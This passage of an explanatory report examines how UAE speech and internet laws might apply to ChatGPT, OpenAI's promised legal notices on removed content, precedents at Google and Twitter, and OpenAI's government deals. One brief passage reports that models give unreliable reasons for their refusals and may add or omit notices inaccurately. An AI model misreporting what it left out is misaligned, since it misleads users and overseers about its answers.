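The authorities enforce the media standards. In August 2026 the National Media Authority took legal action against two people over a livestream they made (Ata, *Advertiser permit suspended for three months over offensive online content*). The authority's chairman, Abdulla Al Hamed, has also said that social media platforms should take responsibility for the harm that misleading content causes (Abigael, 2026, *Making fear and anger profitable fuels fake news*).

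### Websites that internet providers must block

The UAE also controls what its residents can reach online. Its telecoms regulator, now called the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA), issued a blocking policy in July 2008, according to Zawya's *TRA issues regulation policy on Internet Access Management* (2008). A later version, TDRA's *Internet Access Management* (2017), requires the licensed internet providers, Etisalat and Du, to block prohibited material.

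The UAE government's information page *Media regulation* lists 19 categories of blocked material. They include "offences against the UAE and the public order", contempt of religion, "pornography, nudity and vice", and tools for bypassing the blocks. The last category covers anything that a court or another law prohibits, so more material can be blocked without a new policy.

Most blocking has little to do with politics. The providers blocked 883 websites in the first quarter of one year, according to *UAE*, an undated Khaleej Times article. Of these, 435 had pornography-related content and 377 were for phishing or fraud, which leaves 71 for everything else. The count doesn't show how much political material people lose, because a large news site and an abandoned blog each count as one.

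This policy doesn't require OpenAI to do anything, but it gives the government a powerful threat, which is to block ChatGPT entirely. Because ChatGPT encrypts its traffic, an internet provider can't block a single forbidden answer without blocking the whole service. TDRA tells providers to keep permitted material accessible where possible and to ask for guidance where it isn't. That favours leaving ChatGPT open, since nearly all of its answers are harmless, though the regulator makes the decision.

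### Rules that apply to AI

The cybercrime law, issued more than a year before ChatGPT existed, contains an offence that could apply to chatbots. Under Article 54, anyone who creates or modifies an "electronic robot" to spread false news in the UAE faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 1 million dirhams, or both. The law defines an electronic robot as a program for running automated tasks efficiently and quickly. ChatGPT fits that description, but OpenAI doesn't build it to spread false news, so an ordinary mistake by ChatGPT shouldn't count as an offence.

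In September 2026 the National Media Authority warned that using AI to make images or videos of national symbols or public figures without official approval would breach existing media standards, according to Ata, in *Using AI to create images of public figures?*. The UAE Media Council had given the same warning a year earlier, the newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported. ChatGPT can make images, so a request for a picture of the president is one of the clearer cases in which OpenAI might have to restrict the global version, and the restriction would be easy to explain to the user.

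The UAE can write rules for foreign companies, as it did in Federal Decree-Law No. 26 of 2025 on children's online safety. The law covers digital platforms that target users in the country, and the authorities can suspend or block those that don't comply, according to Clyde & Co's *UAE issues landmark Child Digital Safety Law* (2026). None of these rules specifies what a chatbot may write about politics.

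### Whether the law reaches OpenAI, the user or both

Most of the speech offences involve publishing, spreading or promoting something. On an ordinary reading, a person who asks ChatGPT a question in private does none of these. If they post the answer on social media, the law applies as it would to any other post, since it has no exception for machine-written text.

Reading can also be a crime in one narrow case. Under Article 21, people who return to a terrorist group's website to view its content face up to five years in prison.

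OpenAI's position is less certain, but the 2021 law gives the authorities several possible grounds for applying it to the company. Many of the offences apply to anyone who "creates, manages, or supervises a website", and the law's definition of a website includes electronic services. The law also covers offences committed abroad if they affect the UAE's interests or harm its residents. A manager who knew of an offence can be personally liable if their neglect of duty contributed to it.

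Several offences require intent, which would be hard to prove for a single answer. The authorities can instead order a company to remove illegal material or disable access to it, which is simpler. The definition of illegal material is even wider than the list of crimes, and includes anything that would reduce public confidence in a government body or damage friendly relations with another country.

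A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of 300,000 to 1 million dirhams. It has three working days to object. If the authority rejects the objection or doesn't reply within a week, the company has another week to go to court, where a judge makes a final decision in a closed hearing. The maximum fine, about $272,000, would be small for OpenAI, but the attorney general can also have a foreign website blocked, and OpenAI would then lose its users in the country.

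These orders suit a social media post, which stays at one web address. ChatGPT generates each answer on request, and the next person to ask may get different wording. To comply, OpenAI would have to stop the model from producing a whole class of answers, which the order might not define.

The media law may not cover ChatGPT. It defines media as information that "reaches the public" and excludes private correspondence. OpenAI could argue that an answer to one person is more like private correspondence than media. A regulator could reply that ChatGPT answers anyone in the country and often repeats the same material. If the regulator won, OpenAI would be responsible for whatever ChatGPT published there, with or without a licence.

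The law clearly applies to users who share an answer and probably applies to OpenAI through removal orders, but it's doubtful that it applies to users who only ask a question. A message telling users that their request broke the law, like the one in Albergotti's hypothetical, would therefore often be wrong in the UAE. It would also be frightening in a country that has imprisoned people for what they wrote online. A notice should be about the answer, since that is usually the legal problem.

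### What OpenAI has promised to tell users

OpenAI promises to include a legal notice in each affected response. The notice must give the type of information removed and the reason, but it must not reveal the removed material.

That condition makes the wording difficult. Suppose ChatGPT leaves the Sudan accusation out of a summary of criticism of the UAE's foreign policy. A notice could describe the gap in several ways:

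- "Some information is missing for legal reasons" is safe but nearly useless, because the reader can't tell whether the gap concerns Sudan, a trade dispute or a minister's private life.
- "This summary leaves out some accusations about the UAE's role in a foreign conflict, because of Emirati law on false news" identifies the type and the reason, and a reader could find the rest with a short search.
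- A notice that named the militia and the weapons would repeat the accusation, which is what the law may forbid.

The second wording seems closest to OpenAI's promise. But readers would still learn from it that the accusations exist, and an official might object that it damages the country's reputation.

The cybercrime law doesn't say whether a company may tell its users about a removal order, but it lets the authorities decide the "form or manner" of the removal. They could presumably demand that OpenAI leave no sign of it. If they did, OpenAI couldn't keep its promise without disobeying the order, and under Article 64 a company can't use a code of conduct as an excuse for not complying.

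Emirati practice gives some reason to expect the authorities to accept a notice. TDRA requires internet providers to show a message when someone tries to open a blocked page, if their technology allows it. The message must explain how to send feedback and link to the list of prohibited categories. Users can also ask their provider to unblock a page. OpenAI hasn't promised a way to make a similar request, though it would be a useful addition. But OpenAI would give a reason with each answer, while the policy requires only a link to the whole list.

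OpenAI's February statement includes no sample legal notice, and Albergotti described the messages in the UAE as a plan. To document a real notice, someone would need to record the exact question, the answer, the date and the user's location, then ask the same question from another country, because an ordinary refusal could easily be mistaken for one based on local law.

### A question about gay rights

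Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. Suppose a user there asks ChatGPT which countries allow same-sex marriage and what campaigners say in its favour. A list of countries describes foreign law and hardly counts as promotion, but the campaigners' persuasive arguments might.

| Response | What the user sees | What the user learns about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full notice | The list of countries, then a statement that ChatGPT has left out campaigners' arguments because national law bans promoting LGBTQ+ content | What kind of material is missing, and why |
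| Vague refusal | A statement that ChatGPT can't discuss this topic | That something is missing, but not whether the cause is the law, OpenAI's own policy or a fault |
| Silent omission | The list of countries and some general remarks about differing opinions | Nothing |

OpenAI keeps its promise only if it gives the full notice. The message in Albergotti's example, that the request violates the country's law, gives a reason but doesn't identify what is missing. It also seems to replace the whole answer, even though the law in the example would affect only part of it.

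The vague refusal at least gives users a reason to look elsewhere. If ChatGPT leaves out the arguments without saying so, users may conclude that campaigners have none in particular.

OpenAI would find it harder to state the reason in the UAE than in the hypothetical country, because no article of the UAE's cybercrime law mentions homosexuality. The company would have to decide which general provision applied. If it cited the ban on promoting sins, it would in effect be announcing that arguments for gay marriage promote a sin under Emirati law, perhaps before any court had ruled on that. An American company's cautious reading of the law could then become the rule that most people in the country encounter.

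Some related questions should get a full answer. A gay tourist who asks whether a trip to Dubai carries a legal risk needs accurate information, and explaining the law doesn't promote anything. OpenAI also promises easy access to safety-critical information in its consumer products. A filter that blocked every question containing the word "gay" would break that promise for the people most at risk.

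### Why an omission is hard to mark in generated text

A search engine can give an exact notice fairly easily. It finds the pages that match a search, then checks them against a list of addresses it must not show in that country. If it removes three results, it has a record of all three and of the order that required each removal, so it can print a notice at the bottom of the page.

ChatGPT has no list of removed material, because it writes an answer one piece at a time instead of cutting paragraphs from a complete version. Every summary also leaves out most of what someone could say about a subject. To write an accurate notice, the system needs some way to distinguish omissions caused by the law from those it would have made anyway.

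How well ChatGPT can tell users that it has left something out depends on where OpenAI puts the restriction. A filter makes this easiest, because the program that blocks an answer can also record which rule it applied. If the restriction is in a system message, the model has to detect that it's about to include forbidden material, leave it out, and add a notice. It may omit the notice, or add one when it has removed nothing.

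Restrictions from fine-tuning are the hardest to mark with a notice. If training has made the Sudan accusation improbable, the model may never come close to writing it, so nothing prompts a notice. OpenAI could include notices in the training examples so that the model learns to add them to similar answers, but the model would be imitating the examples, with no record of what it had left out. The Oversight Board found that models give unreliable reasons for their refusals, and these notices may be unreliable too.

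OpenAI could get closer to the search engine's method with two steps. The model would first write an unrestricted draft, and a second program would then remove what the law forbids and write the notice based on what it removed. This would take more computing and slow the answer down. OpenAI would also have to create the forbidden text every time, which it might not want to do on a computer in Abu Dhabi.

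Even with this method, a notice that marks what OpenAI removes for the UAE would miss material the model learned to avoid in its original training and any slant ChatGPT has in every country.

### Over-blocking and wrong locations

Because the Emirati provisions are vague and the penalties high, OpenAI has the same incentive as Chinese AI companies to block too much. The official page on media regulation could make this worse, because it still lists the prohibitions of the 1980 press law, including the ban on criticizing the president and the rulers of the emirates. The 2023 law has replaced that law, so a company that based its restrictions on the page would enforce a repealed law.

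Notices would make some mistakes visible. A student who asks about Oscar Wilde's trial or a doctor who asks about HIV prevention can see that something has gone wrong if ChatGPT cites public morals. A sudden rise in notices after an update would also suggest that OpenAI had made the restriction too broad. If ChatGPT omitted material without a notice, users would have to compare answers from two countries to find the same mistakes, which hardly anyone does.

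ChatGPT also has to infer which country a user is in, usually from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. This address can indicate the wrong country. An employee in London may appear to be in the UAE if their company sends its traffic through an office in Dubai. Mobile networks often route a traveller's data through the home country, so a visitor to Dubai with a British phone contract may appear to be in Britain.

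The employee in London would get a notice about a law that doesn't apply there and could report the mistake if the notice named the country. OpenAI's promise to state the reason should cover naming the country, but a notice that said only "due to legal requirements" wouldn't tell the employee which country's law had been applied. The visitor in Dubai would get an unrestricted answer and no notice, and would have no reason to complain.

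Some residents would use a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location. Under Article 10 of the cybercrime law, anyone who disguises an IP address to commit or hide a crime faces a fine of 500,000 to 2 million dirhams, a prison term, or both. It is unclear whether reading an unrestricted answer counts as a crime, so some people will decide not to risk it.

### What happened to notices at Google and Twitter

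Google's experience in China is the best-known precedent. In January 2006 it opened a censored Chinese search site, google.cn. When it removed results because of local law, it told users so in a notice at the bottom of the page. The notice showed that a particular search was sensitive but didn't identify the missing pages. Google stopped censoring the site in March 2010 and sent its visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

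The Chinese government then did the blocking itself. Some searches cut users' connections for a minute or more, and many people blamed Google. In May 2012 Google began to warn users in mainland China when a search term was likely to cause this, and suggested that they change it. It dropped the warning that December without an announcement. This notice, which explained the state's censorship to the people affected by it, lasted just over six months, while the first had lasted as long as Google censored its own results.

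In January 2012 Twitter announced that it could withhold a tweet in one country and leave it visible everywhere else. People in that country saw a grey box with a notice that Twitter had withheld the tweet there. Twitter sent many of the requests to withhold tweets to a public archive. It first used the system that October, against a neo-Nazi group in Germany.

Turkey made far more use of it. Rima Tanash and colleagues at Rice University collected over 20 million Turkish tweets from late 2014 and early 2015 and found that Twitter had withheld more than 250,000 of them, about a hundred times as many as it had reported. Most were political, and many criticised the government. Tuğrulcan Elmas and colleagues later published a worldwide collection of 583,437 withheld tweets from 2012 to mid-2020.

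Within about two years, a system first used against a banned extremist group was thus suppressing ordinary political criticism in another country. But Twitter labeled each withheld tweet, so the researchers could count them, and their count contradicted the company's totals.

### Whether notices hold governments to account

The case for notices is that people can't object to censorship they don't know about. With a notice, users know to look elsewhere and can direct their complaints at the law that caused the gap. Notices may also restrain the government a little, because if an official wants ChatGPT to leave out a scandal, every user who asks about it will learn that the law required an omission, and that could draw more attention to the scandal.

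The notice also benefits OpenAI. If employees and outsiders can see what the company removes, it will find it harder to do a ministry an informal favour and call it legal compliance, because the notice has to include a legal reason.

But notices can also make censorship routine. People who see the same message every week stop reading it, as most do with cookie requests. A notice also lets a company present its compliance as transparency, which makes it easier to agree to the next demand. If OpenAI refused to censor at all, the UAE would have to tolerate the answers or block a service that its residents use at work. Censorship with notices lets the government suppress the answers and keep the service.

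Readers may also trust an unmarked answer more once they have seen notices on others. If ChatGPT marks only some omissions, they could wrongly assume that an answer without a notice is complete.

How strong these objections are depends on what OpenAI would do without the notice. The notice is a clear improvement if the government can already get silent omissions, since it then doesn't need a notice to make them acceptable. The objections have more force if OpenAI would otherwise have refused, as Google eventually did in China. OpenAI hasn't said that any Emirati restriction would lead it to refuse or withdraw, so silent omission is the more realistic alternative, and on balance users in the UAE are better off with the notice.

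A notice in ChatGPT would hold the government to account much better if people other than the user could see it. Withheld tweets carried a public label, so researchers could collect hundreds of thousands of them, but a ChatGPT notice appears only in a user's private conversation. OpenAI could make up for this by publishing how many answers carried a notice in each country, which laws it cited, and which removal orders it received. It has promised only to notify the user, so people outside the company could miss an increase from ten notices a day to ten thousand.

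## What OpenAI has agreed with other governments

OpenAI has agreements with more than a dozen governments. Most of the agreements give teachers, officials or citizens access to ChatGPT and some training in how to use it, and a few adapt it to a country's schools. Most of the reported Emirati plan therefore has precedents. Critics object to the part that would change what ChatGPT writes about politics, which no other government is known to have requested.

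### The offer of May 2025 and who has accepted it

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offered to provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens" in the local language and for the local culture, help the country build data centres, keep improving the security of its models, and raise a national start-up fund with the government. In return, the country would invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. OpenAI wanted ten such projects in the first phase.

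OpenAI said the programme would spread democratic AI, and listed "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control" among the principles of democratic AI. A ChatGPT that repeated a monarchy's political line would be hard to reconcile with this principle. But OpenAI stated the principle in a launch announcement, and it isn't one of the rules in the Model Spec.

RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life* reports that eleven countries had signed up with OpenAI by January 2026, each with a differently structured deal. OpenAI has published no known total since. Malta joined in May and Chile in November, which makes at least thirteen if no country has left. Singapore and Ireland also have national agreements, but they may already be among the eleven, since RTÉ named only a few of those countries.

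The total doesn't mean much because the agreements have little in common. Italy's partner in the education programme is a conference of university rectors, while OpenAI's agreement with Ireland offers training to small businesses. In Argentina, the energy company Sur Energy is leading a proposed data centre project (OpenAI, *Argentina’s AI opportunity*, 2025). Plans can also stall, as when OpenAI paused its British data centre project in April 2026, five months before Osborne was promoting Canada as a site (Constantin, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*, 2026).

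OpenAI met its target of ten projects if each country counts as one, but few countries are known to have received the whole package. The most conspicuous gap is the customized ChatGPT for citizens. Maltese citizens get the ordinary product, Estonia's adapted version is for students, and the one reported for the UAE is for the government.

### Four things a government can get

People use "localized" and "sovereign" for almost any of these agreements, but a government can get four quite different things from OpenAI:

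- Access to an existing product. The government gets the ordinary ChatGPT, or the edition for schools or offices, often with training or a discount. This is by far the most common arrangement.
- Data storage or processing in the country. OpenAI offers storage to organizations in ten countries or regions as a standard option, so this is common too.
- Adaptation to a language or curriculum. The Estonian pilot is the only example OpenAI named in February, when it also said it was exploring pilots with other countries. Jordan and Singapore have tools for their own schools that come close.
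- Adaptation of political content. The only reported case is the UAE, and the evidence for it is what unnamed people told Semafor.

Any of these can come without the others.

| Partner | Product | Users | What is adapted | Who pays | Content or political framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu, with a localized pilot for students | More than 30,000 in the first year | Curriculum and teaching method, in the pilot | State and private partners, through the AI Leap programme | School content; no political change announced |
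| Greece | ChatGPT Edu | Upper-secondary teachers, in a pilot | Teacher training | Not announced; the Onassis Foundation leads the work | No change announced |
| Kazakhstan | ChatGPT Edu | 44,000 active educators | Nothing announced | Not stated by OpenAI | No change announced |
| Jordan | Siraj, an education assistant | Over 1 million students and 100,000 teachers | An assistant for the country's schools | Not stated by OpenAI | School content; no political change announced |
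| Malta | ChatGPT Plus | Citizens who finish a course | The course | Free to citizens for a year; cost to the state not announced | Ordinary product |
| Norway | Data centre | OpenAI, as its first customer | Nothing | OpenAI buys computing from the companies it works with | Not involved |
| South Korea | Flood and water-disaster warnings, under discussion in January 2026 | The state water authority | A system for local conditions | Not announced | Not involved |
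| Chile | Training and advice | Civil servants and start-ups | Nothing yet | No commitment to spend | No change announced |
| US military | ChatGPT Mil | Open to 3 million staff | Security and data handling | The department, under a contract worth up to $200 million | Not disclosed |

### Estonia's version for schools

Estonia's arrangement began in February 2025, when OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Edu, its edition for educational institutions, to Estonian secondary schools, starting with 10th and 11th graders by that September (OpenAI, 2025). The schools get it through AI Leap, a public-private programme launched by Estonia's president and named after Tiger Leap, which began computerizing the country's schools in 1996. Estonians already used ChatGPT heavily, with one active account for every four citizens.

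In January, when OpenAI made education a separate branch of OpenAI for Countries, it reported that the edition had reached more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in universities and secondary schools in its first year (OpenAI, 2026). In May, it reported 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers (OpenAI, 2026). The second count is probably lower because it leaves out the universities.

Neither figure is the number of people using a localized ChatGPT. University students and staff had the standard ChatGPT Edu, and OpenAI wrote in January that high-school students' access begins with small pilots. OpenAI has not said how many students were in the localized pilot when the company cited it in February, but there were probably far fewer than 30,000.

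This version seems to differ from the ordinary one mainly in how it teaches. *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes, l'estratègia d'Estònia per integrar la IA* (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026) describes it as a ChatGPT that asks questions, which schools have tested with students in the last years before university. If a student pastes in an equation, for example, a tool like this might ask what they have tried so far instead of solving it. OpenAI also included local curricula so that the tool can match what an Estonian class is studying.

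OpenAI hasn't said whether it fine-tuned a model for the pilot. It may not have needed to, because it could use a system message to instruct a model to ask questions first, and retrieval to supply the curriculum. OpenAI's study mode, which is available in other countries, guides students with questions in much the same way. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI can fine-tune a model for one country without changing the substance of its answers.

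A curriculum is also hard to separate from politics. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while the Russian government maintains that Estonia joined voluntarily. A tutor that follows the Estonian curriculum will use the word "occupation", as would most historians outside Russia. In a country whose curriculum leaves out a massacre or a coup, an equally faithful tutor would leave it out too. OpenAI could describe both tutors as "localized to the curriculum", but only the second would break OpenAI's promise about the substance of the facts, if that promise applied to ChatGPT Edu at all.

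### What the Estonian results show

The most recent results come from AI Leap's first year. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of OpenAI's November report on education, compares OpenAI's account with AI Leap's own data. Of 828 teachers who answered a survey, 794 had used AI in their work. The 723 who estimated their time savings reported an average of 1.8 hours a week.

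The students' learning app, ITI, did much worse, with a satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents and a net promoter score of -27.5. This means that when people were asked how likely they were to recommend the app, the percentage who gave low marks was 27.5 points higher than the percentage who gave very high ones. OpenAI's February statement doesn't use the name ITI, but the app is probably the localized version, since both are adapted tools for the same students in the same programme.

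A low score doesn't mean that the app fails to teach, because students who want a finished essay will be annoyed by a chatbot that keeps asking them questions, even if they learn more from it. The teachers' enthusiasm doesn't show that anyone learned more either. OpenAI itself wrote that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advised governments to require independent evaluations that the supplier can't refuse. OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying how AI affects learning among 20,000 Estonian students, but there are no results on learning yet.

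The teachers' figures also concern AI in general, not just OpenAI's, and an Estonian teacher who distrusts one chatbot can easily try another. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), published in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports on a spring survey of nearly 800 teachers. Most of those using AI chose ChatGPT, but a third also used Google's Gemini.

Schools differed widely in how well they managed. A participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April, and wrote in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) that some schools couldn't even create accounts or change passwords. Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026) describes discussions with 950 students at 18 schools, who most often said that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates. The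 programme is nevertheless expanding to vocational schools in its second year. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reported that its director, Ivo Visak, knew of no vocational school that didn't want to join.

### Estonia's worry about foreign values

Estonia has also examined the risks of its programme, and one of its concerns resembles the UAE's. The foundation behind AI Leap commissioned an independent assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, whose working group studied the programme and its learning app from January to June 2026. The group identified 12 risks. One, which it called "value drift", was that an app controlled by an outside provider could convey values that conflict with the Estonian state's. Another was that the app might not draw enough on Estonian teaching materials and culture, which could threaten the Estonian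 language.

Al Olama, the Emirati AI minister, has a similar complaint about chatbots that dilute national identity. The Emirati complaint is harder to dismiss as a pretext for censorship because Estonia, a free country, shares it. But the two governments would be protecting different values. Freedom of speech is a fundamental value of the Estonian state, so a tutor that hid criticism of the government would itself be a case of value drift. Emirati law requires the media to respect state policy, so the same tutor could count as well aligned in the UAE.

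The Tartu group also warned that price increases could burden the state budget and that a failure at the provider could interrupt teaching. It didn't consider a domestic app an obvious solution, because one built with Estonia's own skills and computers might be worse and less secure than a foreign service. It stressed that these are scenarios, not predictions.

Emanuele Bardone of the University of Tartu said that other governments may struggle to copy the programme, in Education Technology Society's *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, a podcast about how the Estonian government was able to take its approach. An outside review that the programme pays for and then publishes is one of the easier parts to copy. The Emirati government version has no known review of this kind.

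### Other education agreements

The first eight members of OpenAI's Education for Countries program were Estonia, Greece, Italy's university rectors, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the UAE. Singapore joined in May 2026. OpenAI offers each member some mix of ChatGPT Edu, teacher training and research on learning.

OpenAI signed a memorandum with the Greek government in September 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The school pilot under this agreement began cautiously, with teachers at upper-secondary schools, chosen from different regions and social backgrounds. The Onassis Foundation, a private charity, leads the work, and officials from the prime minister's office and the education ministry help oversee it. A separate programme supports start-ups and accepted 21 of 240 applicants.

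In May 2026, two Greek ministries set rules for AI in secondary schools, according to PyTorchKR's summary. Schools take part voluntarily, a trained teacher must supervise, and each participating school names an AI coordinator. The rules ban fully automated grading and the profiling of students or teachers, and require a privacy assessment before a school introduces a tool. Greece did not change the chatbot itself, only how schools may use it. This protects students without giving a ministry any influence over the chatbot's answers, and the same rules would work equally well with another company's product.

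Kazakhstan's deployment is larger. OpenAI reported in May that educators in all 20 regions can use ChatGPT Edu and that more than 84,000 have completed training. In the first month, 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts. That averages about 34 each, or a little more than one a day, so the typical teacher was trying the tool out rather than relying on it. Nine in ten of those surveyed called it useful for work. OpenAI has not mentioned any adaptation to the Kazakh language or curriculum.

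In Slovakia, university staff reported saving about five hours a week, nearly three times the Estonian teachers' estimate. Both figures are self-reported and cover different jobs, so the difference may come from the survey questions as much as from the tool.

Jordan is a more interesting precedent for the UAE because a state body there leads the work on a chatbot for a large part of the population. OpenAI counts Siraj, an education assistant, among the results of its programme. It says over 1 million students and 100,000 teachers have "engaged" with Siraj, which could include students who opened it once. Jordan's National Council for Future Technology leads the wider initiative, which also covers public services. If the state or a contractor runs Siraj as its own product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI's rules treat that operator as a developer and make the consumer red lines optional.

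There is no evidence that anyone has given Siraj a political slant. But OpenAI apparently already supports a state chatbot that the public uses, which would be the riskier form of the Emirati project. The risk is greater with children, who are less likely to know what an answer about history has left out.

Singapore's education ministry and its government technology agency build their own tools with OpenAI's support, including one that helps students practise their mother tongues, which in Singapore's schools are mainly Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. OpenAI supplies the model, and the government adapts the product to local languages itself. A government that works this way needs capable engineers, but it doesn't need OpenAI to train a separate model.

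### Malta and Chile

Malta's agreement is the simplest of the large ones. Citizens take a course developed by the University of Malta on what AI can and can't do, then get a year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid subscription, at no cost to them. OpenAI (2026) said the partnership was tailored to Malta's needs, but the tailoring is in the course, and the chatbot is the same one subscribers get elsewhere. OpenAI's strictest promises about localization should apply to it, because the company offers it directly to consumers.

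Because the subscription lasts only a year, Malta's government may have to decide whether to pay again once people depend on it. OpenAI has not disclosed what Malta paid for the first year.

Chile's agreement commits its government to even less. OpenAI and the science ministry signed a non-binding memorandum on 17 November 2026. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and advise start-ups. OpenAI stated that the memorandum sets "no investment or purchasing commitment", and a joint team still has to write the first work plan. The agreement is supported by a US Commerce Department programme that promotes American AI abroad and has OpenAI as an anchor partner. Abu Dhabi, by contrast, signed four agreements the same month and already had a pilot running.

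Chile has pursued cultural adaptation separately. According to Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), Chile led the February launch of Latam-GPT, a language model that institutions in several Latin American countries built because existing systems represented the region's languages and cultures poorly. A country can therefore use an American product for office work and still develop a regional model for what that product does badly. Nothing in the announcement of OpenAI for Chile suggests that the ministry asked OpenAI for a Chilean ChatGPT.

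### Data that stays in the country

Many governments want their data kept within their borders for privacy, security or legal reasons. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* distinguishes between storing data in a country and processing it there. New customers of ChatGPT's business and education editions can have their conversations and files stored in Australia, Canada, Europe, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom or the United States at no extra charge.

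Local processing is much rarer. OpenAI can keep the computing that produces the answers within Europe, the United States or the UAE, but so far nowhere else. The UAE therefore has an option that Japan, Britain and every other country outside Europe and the United States lack. This is the only verifiable benefit to the UAE that might count as special treatment.

The Emirati service offers only GPT-5.2, an older model, and users can't generate images. Logins and request routing may still take place abroad, and web searches send data to outside companies. OpenAI lists no Emirati variant of the model, though a version made for one government might not appear among the standard options.

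Norway's agreement has been about data centres from the start. OpenAI is working with the companies building one there and will be its first customer, as it is in the UAE. In September 2025 OpenAI described the Norwegian project as "sovereign AI capacity", although the project involves no known change to a model.

OpenAI's talks with South Korea had even less to do with chatbots. In January, the company was discussing a real-time warning system with the government's water authority, to protect against floods and other water disasters that climate change makes worse. Such a system needs local data on rivers and rainfall, but it raises almost none of the questions about speech that chatbots raise.

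### A ChatGPT for the US military

OpenAI also makes versions of ChatGPT for governments in the United States. In 2025 it combined its existing work for American agencies into OpenAI for Government, which includes ChatGPT Gov. Under an access deal announced in September 2026, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, federal, state, local and tribal governments pay no licence fee (normally $15 per user a month) and half the usual price for usage.

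On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the AI platform of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Department staff would use it to summarise policy documents, draft contracts and write internal reports, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The data would stay in the government's environment, and OpenAI would not train its public models on it.

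Military Times (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August. Staff can use it for sensitive but unclassified information, and it supports conversations, files and custom chatbots. Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend it for combat. The platform it runs on had already attracted 1.7 million users with Gemini.

A separate chatbot for a government is therefore not unusual for OpenAI, but the public knows less about the UAE government's version than about ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI and the Pentagon announced ChatGPT Mil six months before its launch and have described its features, users and security level. The only information about the UAE government's version comes from anonymous remarks to a reporter.

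Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has said how ChatGPT Mil's answers differ from those of the ordinary ChatGPT. The Pentagon called it "tailored to warfighter needs", and OpenAI wrote that its safeguards support "all lawful uses". That suggests the military version may answer some requests that the consumer product refuses, but neither has given examples. Supporting "all lawful uses" could conflict with OpenAI's universal red lines, which forbid mass surveillance whether or not it is lawful. If Congress or a court permitted a broad surveillance programme, OpenAI would have to decide which of its two statements applied.

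The American government also sets political conditions for the AI models its officials use. In July 2025, before the Emirati case, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Supporters see the order as a ban on political bias. Critics say a government that defines neutrality for its suppliers can use the definition to impose its own views. The announcements about ChatGPT Mil do not mention any change made because of the order.

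In January the Navy made GenAI.mil its mandatory AI platform for sensitive unclassified work and told its units to switch by the end of April. The platform now offers ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, so a naval officer who suspects that one model has left something out can put the same document into another without breaking any security rule. The UAE could give its officials a similar check by offering models from several companies, which would cost far less than an audit.

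### Other governments with strict speech laws

If the UAE's reported request were part of a trend, similar requests would most likely come from governments that already punish online speech, as several of OpenAI's partners do. Jordan's 2023 cybercrime law covers false news and "character assassination", and Kazakhstan's criminal code makes it an offence to knowingly spread false information. A 2019 law in Singapore lets ministers order people and websites to publish corrections.

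None of these three governments is known to have asked OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT that follows that country's speech laws. But a ministry would have no reason to announce such a request, and OpenAI doesn't publish a list of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether nobody has asked, OpenAI has refused, or an adapted version is already in use.

The school deployments are easier to check than an internal tool for officials. A Kazakh teacher can ask ChatGPT Edu about the protests of January 2022, in which more than 200 people died, then ask the ordinary ChatGPT the same question in the same language. If only the school edition consistently left out the shootings by security forces, researchers would have good reason to suspect it had been adapted. Among tens of thousands of users, someone would probably notice a crude restriction, but a subtle one could go unnoticed for much longer.

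Other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia and China, can get a compliant chatbot from domestic AI companies, so they don't need to negotiate with OpenAI.

### What rival companies offer

OpenAI's competitors offer governments many of the same things. Google had a military version of Gemini on GenAI.mil from the platform's launch in December 2025, almost nine months before ChatGPT arrived. It also sells a version of Gemini that organizations can run on their own machines without an internet connection. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would process requests to its Copilot assistant within 15 countries, including the UAE, by the end of 2026. Also in November 2025, Anthropic and Iceland's education ministry announced a pilot that gives teachers Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

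These agreements cover access and data. None of the three companies is known to have offered a foreign government a chatbot with adapted political content, but they don't publish lists of government requests for such changes. The public might never find out if one of them agreed to what OpenAI refused, or refused what OpenAI agreed to.

Anthropic has had the most public dispute with a government over limits on the use of its technology. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. While negotiating a contract, Anthropic pressed the department to agree not to use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly criticised models that "won't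 allow you to fight wars". President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

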